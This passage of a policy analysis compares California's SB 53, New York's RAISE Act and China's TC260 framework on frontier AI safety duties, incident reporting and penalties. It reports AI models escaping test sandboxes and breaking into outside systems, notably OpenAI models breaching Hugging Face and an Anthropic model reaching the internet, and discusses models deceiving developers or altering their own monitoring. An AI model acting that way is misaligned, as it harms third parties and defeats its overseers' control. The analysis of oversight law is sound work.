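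The threshold could also be lower. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks criticized a draft federal bill that set it at 10^25 operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. None of the four Chinese models in the table above would reach even this threshold. K3 would reach it with about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2, so the lower threshold would probably cover K3.

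California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the act's definitions of covered models and developers. It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align its recommendations with any definition in federal law that fits the act's purposes. A federal threshold of 10^25 could therefore influence California's threshold.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They see the act's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. If so, a threshold that leaves out K3 works against that purpose, because the state learns nothing from K3's developer about a model that many Americans may be using. Singer and colleagues also expect many governments to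 want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, even if they don't adopt the rest of California's approach.

California could use different thresholds for different duties. It could keep 10^26 for the frontier AI framework, which takes a lot of work, and set a much lower threshold for incident reports, which require little work unless something goes wrong. The act already encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, but does not require them to.

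## What developers must do and what they are advised to do

The California and New York acts mostly require a large frontier developer to write documents, publish some, send others to the state and keep the promises it makes in them. TC260 advises companies on more of the work itself, from training a model to retiring it, but its advice is voluntary.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York because all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

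### The frontier AI framework

A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The text of SB 53 in the AGORA database lists ten subjects for the company to describe:

1. how it uses national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them;
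3. the mitigations it applies after those assessments;
4. how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. its use of outside assessors;
6. when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. how it protects the weights of unreleased models;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
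9. the internal governance that ensures staff carry all this out;
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York took over the same language, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

A company can cover a subject without promising much. On outside assessors, one company might write that it consults university experts when it sees a need, while another writes that independent biologists will test every new model for two weeks before release. Because a developer must comply with its own framework, the second company has taken on a legal duty and the first has hardly any. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording. Publishing the frameworks discourages this somewhat, but only if customers, journalists and competitors read them closely enough to compare them.

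The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Suppose a developer raises its threshold for biological risk on 1 June and releases a model on 5 June that would have failed under the old threshold. The act seems to let it wait until 1 July to publish the change. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments on 5 June, so an attentive reader might notice the change before July.

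### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A company below the revenue threshold only has to include its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The company doesn't have to disclose whether anyone has tested the model's ability to help with pathogens.

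Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can include all this in a system card or model card, which many developers already publish to describe a new model's tests and behaviour.

The act sets no length or level of detail for these summaries. One developer could report that eight virologists had graded the model's answers to 200 laboratory questions, give the scores, and add that an outside group had repeated a quarter of the tests. Another could write that it had assessed biological risk under its framework, found the risk acceptable and used no outside evaluators. Both reports would probably comply, although the second gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

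Developers also have some freedom over when they must produce a new report. The act does not define "substantially modified", and it leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides. A company that updates a model every few weeks might treat each update as minor, even if the updates together made the model much more capable. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, which is sensible because evaluators need access before anyone can report the results.

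### What a company may redact

A developer may remove information from its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's amended act has the same rules.

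Some redactions are easy to defend. Publishing a series of questions that led a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, would help attackers. Redactions to protect trade secrets are easier to abuse, because a company could argue that detailed test results would show competitors where its model is weak. Neither act requires an official to approve redactions in advance. This makes the duty to keep the original important, because investigators can later compare it with the published version.

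### Risks from models used inside the company

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify to the office in writing. In New York, the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule, Davis Polk reports.

The requirement applies to "any assessment", and the company decides how often to carry one out. Its framework must describe its approach to internal risk, but if it planned one full assessment a year, three of its four quarterly summaries might contain nothing new.

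These summaries are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Without this protection, a company might have to reveal what an unreleased model can do or where its monitoring is weak. But confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from checking the assessments. The only readers who can find a mistake are the office's staff, who would need considerable technical knowledge to do so.

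### New York's disclosure statement

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. Each developer must list every name it does business under, the addresses of its main office and each New York office, and everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. A privately held developer must also name anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership changes.

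None of this describes the model or its dangers. The ownership list could still be of some use, because the revenue test combines the revenue of companies under common control. If one investor controlled two AI developers, officials might learn from the first company's statement that the second was also large enough to have the full set of duties.

The department's power to make rules may prove more important than the statement. According to Wiley Rein, the new office can impose further reporting or publication requirements. It could require large developers to include test scores in their transparency reports without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over what companies publish.

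### False statements about risk

California bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

The ban also covers statements outside the required documents. If a chief executive told an interviewer that the company's model could not help anyone make a weapon when internal tests showed that it could, the statement might break the law. A company might also mislead by publishing only the tests its model passed, even if every published figure was correct. Small frontier developers, whose reports contain nothing on catastrophic risk, may stay silent about it but may not lie, and no other rule governs how they discuss it.

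New York's amended act contains the same two prohibitions, but Davis Polk points out that it provides no way to enforce the general one, which covers statements about catastrophic risk.

### Whistleblower protection in California

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent the report. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

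Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Davis Polk notes that New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

The main criticism of California's whistleblower protection is that it covers too few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. For example, an engineer who maintains a company's servers might notice that a model has been changing its own monitoring software. The special protection probably would not apply, because assessing catastrophic risk is not part of this engineer's job. Outside contractors, whom companies often hire to test models, also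 seem to be excluded because the definition is limited to employees.

The engineer would still have some protection, because California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities, including a violation of SB 53. But the engineer would have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This is a serious gap, because SB 53 does not make it illegal to build or release a dangerous model.

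The critics of the narrow definition seem to have the better case. A defender could reply that covered employees are the ones who see the risk assessments and can judge them, and that a wider rule would produce many reports from people who had misunderstood what they saw. But the attorney general can set aside a mistaken report fairly easily, and far more harm could result if people are afraid to make a correct one.

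### No required level of safety, and the release bar New York dropped

Neither act sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A large developer could find that its model gives substantial help with nerve agents, publish a summary of that result, and release the model the same day. It would break either act only if its own framework ruled this out or if it had misled people about the danger. SB 53 imposes no general duty of care. California's legislature did write in the act's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the findings only explain the act's purpose.

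New York's original act went further by banning developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment and to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The March 2026 amendment removed the ban, and neither Davis Polk nor Wiley Rein lists anything similar among the duties in the final act.

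The prohibition left developers considerable discretion. No official had to approve a model in advance, so the developer would have made the first judgement about its own product. Because the bill did not define "unreasonable", the developer could have decided that almost any risk was reasonable.

Even so, its removal changed what the attorney general could argue. Under the original text, the state could have argued that a company should not have released a model even if the company's documents were complete and accurate. Under the amended act, a case has to be about the documents, whether a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise. Other laws, such as those on negligence, may still apply after somebody is hurt.

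AEI defends New York's final approach in its report, arguing that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. This argument is convincing against detailed technical requirements, which might be out of date within a year. It is less convincing against New York's original prohibition, which named no particular test or safeguard and so could have applied to new kinds of model without amendment.

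### The Framework's advice at each stage

The guidelines in version 3.0 of China's Framework cover four stages of an AI system: researching and developing the model, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. In the Chinese text, the advice on use is longer than the advice on any other stage.

CCTV News summarizes the role of companies in version 3.0 as building safety into a product's design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal. Withdrawal is easy to overlook. For example, a company that shuts down a customer service agent should also cancel the agent's passwords and access to payment systems, or an attacker might take them over.

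**Research and development.** Testing has been central to this stage since version 1.0, in which TC260 told developers to run safety tests regularly, define each test's aims and scope beforehand, and combine manual with automated testing. It suggested trying models in simulated environments and writing detailed reports with plans for improvement. Developers were also supposed to secure the training environment and keep earlier versions of a product so they could revert if a new one failed.

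Li Yangchun, whose institute helped write version 3.0, told CCTV News that the content, scope and setting of tests should now change as the technology changes. Routine assessments would take place at set stages, and emergency tests could be run at any time. This is useful advice for any developer, because a test designed for a chatbot would miss many of the ways an agent can fail.

**Deployment.** In version 1.0, TC260 advised service providers to publish what their products could do, where they were unreliable and whom they were for, and to explain prohibited uses in plain terms. The basic part of a California transparency report covers similar information. Version 3.0 also has a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new technology under official supervision. The principles describe sandboxes as a way to allow for error while controlling the risk.

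**Operation.** Under version 1.0, the company running a system should monitor risks in real time and check that it can maintain a minimum level of service during a fault or an attack. TC260 has since issued practice guidelines, covered in *AI Safety in China #23*, on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents. According to CCTV News, the aim of emergency planning in version 3.0 is to be able to detect a problem, locate its source and deal with it. For an agent that has begun sending payments to the wrong account, this might mean an alarm, a record of each action the agent took, and a staff member with authority to suspend it.

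Version 1.0 of China's framework advised government departments and operators of critical infrastructure not to rely completely on AI for decisions. It also advised them to record when people rejected an AI's decision and study why they had disagreed. These records can help check whether people are still exercising control. For example, if a power station's staff approved all 4,000 of a system's recommendations in a year, they might have stopped reading them. Version 2.0 added that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, with emergency stops for extreme situations.

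The table compares this advice with the duties in the two state acts. The advice comes from version 3.0 or official descriptions of it, unless the table names another version.

| The Framework's advice | Counterpart in the state acts |
|---|---|
| Test throughout a system's life | Partial: large developers describe and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Have third parties check the company's own assessment | Partial: large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
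| Publish capabilities, limits and prohibited uses (1.0) | Close, for intended uses and restrictions |
| Secure the training environment (1.0) | Partial: large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights |
| Plan for emergencies | Close, for critical safety incidents at large developers |
| Keep human decisions at critical stages (2.0) | Partial: large developers describe how they manage models that get around oversight in internal use |
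| Be able to return to an earlier version (1.0) | None |
| Try new technology in a regulatory sandbox | None |
| Withdraw systems safely | None |
| Follow safety advice as a user | None |

Some state duties have no real equivalent in the Framework either. A voluntary document cannot compel a company to send the government quarterly summaries or declare its owners, make a false statement unlawful, or protect an employee from dismissal. These duties help outsiders find out whether a company is doing what it promised, which is also where TC260's advice is weakest. The public might not be able to tell whether a Chinese developer had followed the testing advice or ignored it. Companies do have some incentive to show that they comply. Wen Yuheng told CCTV News that a company which voluntarily adopts the practices in version 3.0 will gain credibility with consumers and users.

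Neither approach works well if the tests are poor. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called version 2.0's proposal for an AI safety assessment system particularly notable, but described the science of measuring AI safety as relatively immature everywhere, including China. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre told CCTV News that, besides tests of safety guardrails, China lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors (hidden flaws that let an attacker take control later) in open-source components. American developers face the same scientific problem, because summarizing a test accurately does not make its results reliable.

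### What companies have published

The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frontier AI frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The act requires large developers to cover a common list of items in their frameworks and to follow what they publish.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose in December 2025. The framework covers cyberattack, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This is understandable, because a company may want to set goals without risking a penalty for missing them. But readers need to know which document contains a given commitment. If the stricter commitments are all in the voluntary policy, the law adds little to them beyond the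 ban on misleading statements.

An early dispute over OpenAI shows that people can disagree about what even a detailed framework requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods.

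The disagreement was partly about how to read a passage that OpenAI had written. If a company can interpret an unclear promise in its own favour after a release, the duty to comply with its framework is much weaker. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because it could compare the framework with the model's safety report. Under a law that kept both documents confidential, the public would have depended on the state to notice the problem.

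These two cases are too few to show how complete the industry's documents are. A proper review would involve checking each large developer's framework for all ten subjects, then comparing its promises with the transparency report for each new model. The first step is fairly mechanical, but the second is harder, especially where a company has promised only to take "appropriate" measures.

### Disclosure as groundwork for later rules

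Supporters of the state acts can accept much of this criticism and still defend the acts. In their view, lawmakers do not yet know which tests predict a disaster or which safeguards prevent one, and will find out through compulsory disclosure. Singer, Bateman and colleagues take this view of California's act, and the legislature's findings refer to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment".

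Suppose that over three years five developers publish their thresholds for biological risk, and four of them require outside testing before release. Lawmakers could then make outside testing compulsory, knowing that it is practical and roughly how long it takes, which they could not easily have known in 2025. Disclosure might also show that a popular safeguard often fails, which would be a reason not to require it.

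How much lawmakers learn depends on what the documents contain, and the acts are not ideally designed to inform them. Companies choose their own thresholds and tests, so their results may not be comparable. The internal-use summaries go only to officials, although companies may keep their most advanced models in-house for months before release. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish information about whistleblower reports each year, but only in anonymized and combined form. This information may be very limited if only a few employees are eligible to report.

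New York could correct some of this by regulation, for example by requiring a common format for test results. Companies that operate in both states would probably use the same format in California, so the rule could give regulators there better evidence too.

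## Incident reports, tested on the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of 2026

California and New York also expect to learn about dangerous models from incident reports, which developers must file soon after something goes wrong. A prominent test of California's rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California decided that the breach did not meet the threshold for a report.

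### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, and New York copied the list into its amended act.

| Kind of incident | Must someone have died or been injured? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Yes, more than 50 people, unless property losses exceed $1 billion |
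| People lose control of a frontier model | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

Stealing a model's weights is therefore not a critical safety incident in itself. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or injury, and by then the harm might be impossible to trace to the stolen copy.

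Loss of control is reportable if it causes even one minor injury, such as a broken wrist, but financial damage alone doesn't make it reportable. If an escaped model destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, it would not meet this test, and the loss would also be too small to count as a catastrophic risk that had materialized.

The clause on deception does not apply within an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, someone testing an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, in April 2026 asked it to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so. Lawmakers might want an exception for such cases, because a developer should not have to report a model for doing what a tester asked. But Mythos then found a way to reach the wider internet, and it is less clear that the exception should cover conduct that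 goes beyond the test.

Lawmakers narrowed the list shortly before SB 53 passed. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that recent amendments had limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and listed this among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The amended clauses were presumably those on weights and loss of control, which both now require death or bodily injury. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill more generally to lobbying by the technology industry.

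### Deadlines, recipients and publicity

The table compares California's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, with the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
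| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who else may receive them | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies, including the attorney general |
| Access through public records requests | None | None |
| Yearly anonymized report | From January 2027 | From January 2028, with any recommended changes to the act |

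New York's reporting period is shorter and also starts earlier. Suppose engineers suspect that a critical safety incident has occurred but need three weeks to confirm it. In California, they could argue that they did not "discover" the incident until they had confirmed it. In New York, the 72 hours would begin once they had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A developer might claim that it could wait for the later of New York's two starting points, because the clause joins them with "or", but that reading would leave the words about reasonable belief with almost no effect.

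The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident, which leaves an odd gap. Suppose an escaped model is interfering with a hospital's ventilators but has not yet harmed a patient. Read literally, neither act requires the developer to tell anyone within 24 hours, unless the model has also deceived the developer in the way the fourth clause describes. Most companies would surely call the hospital and the police anyway, but a rule about imminent danger should not apply only after someone has been hurt.

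Members of the public can also report incidents in both states. They must give the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and state whether it involved a model's internal use, which an outsider will often not know. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

Both states may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. A developer that chose this option in New York would have to send the state a copy of each report when it filed the report with the federal government. California's act does not require copies, so state officials might have to ask the federal government for them.

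The public will learn little from individual reports. The Office of Emergency Services must deliver its first yearly summary on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Johnson (2025) notes in CalMatters that the summary is anonymized, so the public will not learn which models were involved. The summary may be very short if few events meet the definition.

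### The breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it had disabled some safeguards so the results would show the models' true abilities. It ran the tests in a sandbox that was supposed to keep the models away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems.

The models got out and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, then into Hugging Face's systems. A highly capable, unreleased OpenAI research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Agents had already communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July.

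Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company had already gone to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Booth calls the breach serious and its immediate consequences limited, but says similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage. On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which links to its technical report and to a separate investigation by the evaluator METR.

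### Applying the four clauses

SB 53 was in force at the time and could have covered the unreleased research model, because the act defines a frontier model by its training compute rather than its release. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the model, but a highly capable model from a leading laboratory probably passed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

**Access to weights.** Most models stored on Hugging Face are open-weight models that anyone can download. Even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights, the clause would also require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any.

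**A catastrophic risk that materialized.** The models' actions closely match the conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and they seem to have evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The clause requires harm from a risk that has materialized, so it does not cover the breach merely because the same models might have done far more damage elsewhere.

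**Loss of control.** Booth reports that observers regard the breach as the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario that had long worried researchers. The clause still does not apply, because the loss of control did not injure anyone.

**Deception of the developer.** This is the only clause under which OpenAI might have had to report. It has three conditions:

1. the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring;
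2. it must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
3. its conduct must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The models got around OpenAI's controls, but not necessarily by deception. The first condition might be satisfied if they disguised their messages or hid their activity from OpenAI's monitoring, but probably not if they only exploited software flaws.

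On the second condition, KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading seems too broad. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to find out whether models would deceive the company. If the exception covered every safety test, a developer would never have to report a model that deceived it during testing, however dangerous the deception was.

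The third condition could be argued either way. The agents broke into a real company unaided, which shows that they can carry out an unsupervised cyberattack, one of the routes to catastrophe listed in the act. OpenAI could reply, as its technical report concludes, that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. But catastrophic risk under the act includes risk from internal use, and those safeguards did not stop the models during the internal tests.

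California said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that the answer "seems far from clear". The state's conclusion is clearly right for the three clauses that require harm. It is defensible for the clause on deception, but there it depends on how the agents behaved, which a company will usually know long before officials do.

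California may still have learned something through another part of the act. If the breach led OpenAI to reassess catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, it had to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment in its next regular submission, which could arrive months after the breach.

### The RAISE Act and two broader definitions

New York's amended act, had it been in force, would have led to the same result, because its four clauses are identical to California's. Its 72-hour deadline would not have helped, since there was no critical safety incident to report. If OpenAI had been required to report and had learned the essential facts on 16 July, its deadline would have been 19 July in New York and 31 July in California. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, between these two dates.

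OpenAI might have had an additional defence in New York, because the act covers only models with some presence in the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would easily meet this condition if New Yorkers could use it. The unreleased research model that did most of the hacking might not meet it if it ran only on computers outside the state.

New York's original act would probably have covered the breach. It required developers to report certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no such harm had happened. These events included a frontier model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. The breach seems to fit both descriptions. OpenAI could have disputed whether it showed an increased risk of critical harm, but would not have had to determine whether its models were deceptive or only persistent. Best Law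 Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours after discovery. The March 2026 amendment kept this deadline but replaced the definition of a reportable event.

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a similar list and the same 72-hour deadline. Both states therefore considered a test based on warning signs but adopted one based mainly on harm.

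New York could partly reverse this without new legislation. Its new office can impose additional reporting requirements, as Morrison Foerster notes, so it might require large developers to report whenever a model enters another organization's systems without permission. A company might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the legislature had already decided which incidents developers must report.

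### Wiener's criticism and OpenAI's request

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53. Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for the governor, replied that Wiener had also written SB 53 and that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

This reply is only partly convincing. The act requires a yearly review of which models and developers it applies to, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. The legislature can change that definition at any time, as it can any law.

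Other incidents strengthen Wiener's argument. After OpenAI's disclosure, the public learned that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' live systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier, undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. The May case is the most worrying because it suggests the public cannot rely on companies to disclose such events voluntarily. OpenAI did disclose its part in the Hugging Face breach, but only after the victim had announced the attack.

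On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the act. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the act to "be amended to expand safeguards".

OpenAI's two main proposals would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

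This wording would cover the Hugging Face breach, and the word "could" would let it apply before any damage had occurred. But a model's break-in to its own developer's research systems, which was part of what OpenAI's models did in July, would not be covered by itself because it would not affect a third party. The definition also would not clearly cover a model that took a hospital's website offline without exposing any records, or one that copied itself to a server it had rented.

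The request may also serve OpenAI's interests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, considers what wider duties could cost OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI already pays for the staff and software needed to monitor every training run, while a startup would have to hire the staff and build the software from scratch. This is a reason to examine the details and consider lighter duties for small developers, but it is a weak argument against requiring companies to report break-ins, since a report costs little to write.

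OpenAI made its request only ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August. By Newsom's deadline of 30 September, two bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813, had become law. They create a state-recognized system of AI audits that includes independent verification organizations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). WilmerHale's key takeaways from the session do not mention a change to SB 53, and the gap in reporting seems to have remained. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

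The new audit laws could help indirectly, since an outside auditor might notice a failure that a company had overlooked. But auditors usually examine a company's procedures at intervals, so officials would not learn from an audit within days that a model had entered somebody else's network.

### Whether developers should report near misses

The legislature's findings in SB 53 support a broader rule. They describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond when models develop capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public". If the government hears only about deaths and injuries, it will often be too late to respond. Engineers can also learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster, with much less harm.

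However, a broad rule could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, because models often cheat on tests or try actions their developers did not expect. It might also discourage demanding tests. If each attempted escape led to paperwork and perhaps bad publicity, a company might give its models easier tasks or keep more safeguards on, and so learn less about what the models can do.

A sensible compromise would be to require a report whenever a model enters a computer system outside its developer's control without the owner's permission. Engineers could apply this test quickly, without estimating catastrophic risk or deciding whether a model had been deceptive. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and the German website, but not most misbehaviour inside a sandbox. It would miss some serious internal failures, such as an agent disabling its developer's monitoring, so lawmakers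 might add those separately.

### China's advice and binding rules

Version 3.0 of the Framework appeared two months after the breach. Its examples of unexpected behaviour include a model that broke out of a test and entered a real outside system. TC260 does not name a company. The description closely fits OpenAI's models, but Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar cases, and TC260 might have had more than one in mind. In the Framework's section on cyberattacks, TC260 adds that advanced models have repeatedly overcome the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

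TC260 therefore treats this kind of event as a safety problem, although California did not require OpenAI to report it. TC260's voluntary advice on incidents is mostly about preparation. Version 1.0 of the framework called for sharing information about AI threats and for emergency plans and drills, and version 3.0 again calls for emergency response.

China's binding rules on reporting come mainly from cybersecurity law. The CAC's Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to organizations that run networks in China or provide services through them. They sort incidents into four grades: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. Operators must report incidents in the top three grades quickly:

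- operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour;
- central government bodies have two hours;
- most other operators have four hours to notify the provincial branch of the CAC.

An operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must also submit a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

The Chinese thresholds are far lower than those for catastrophic risk in the American acts. An incident is at least relatively major if, for example, it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000. California's figure of $1 billion is more than a thousand times as high. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Chinese measures cover ordinary cyberattacks and the state acts cover disasters. American companies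 may also have to report cyberattacks under other laws.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory's models escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company that hosts AI models. If the damage reached the threshold, the hosting company would have four hours to report it. The laboratory would also have to report if the models had done enough damage to its own network. Both duties depend on damage to a network, regardless of the cause. If the models entered the hosting company's systems and left without doing much harm, the incident might rank only as "general", and neither company would face the four-hour deadline.

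China's binding measures on generative AI may not fill this gap. They require providers to deal with any illegal content they discover and report it to the authorities, but they do not apply to organizations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. They would probably not cover an unreleased research model like OpenAI's. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have a near miss of the kind TC260 warns about without a clear duty under either set of rules to tell the government.

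## Legal force and enforcement

A large frontier developer that ignores California's or New York's act risks a civil penalty, usually of no more than a few million dollars. China's Framework is not legally binding, but a company that ignores it may still break binding Chinese rules on some of the same issues. Regulators can then suspend the company's service, a power that neither state act gives officials.

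### Penalties under the two state acts

In both states, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that does not comply;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

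The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, according to the statutory text in AGORA. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amended act. In both states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

The March 2026 amendment cut New York's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster, though some summaries still give the old figures. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she objected in an accompanying memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT. That is a reason to write clearer duties, but it does not explain the lower fines.

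Neither act specifies how to count violations. Suppose a large developer carries out an internal risk assessment every quarter but sends no summaries for a year. If each missing summary is a violation, the maximum penalty would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, where the first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. If a court treated the whole year as one violation, the maximum would be $1 million in either state. New York's act also does not specify whether a violation counts as "subsequent" only after a court has ruled on an earlier one.

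The penalties in both acts apply only to large frontier developers. A startup with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but neither act sets a fine for breaching these duties. New York's penalty section does cover false statements about catastrophic risk by large developers, so Davis Polk's point that the state provides no way to enforce its general ban on such statements holds only for smaller developers.

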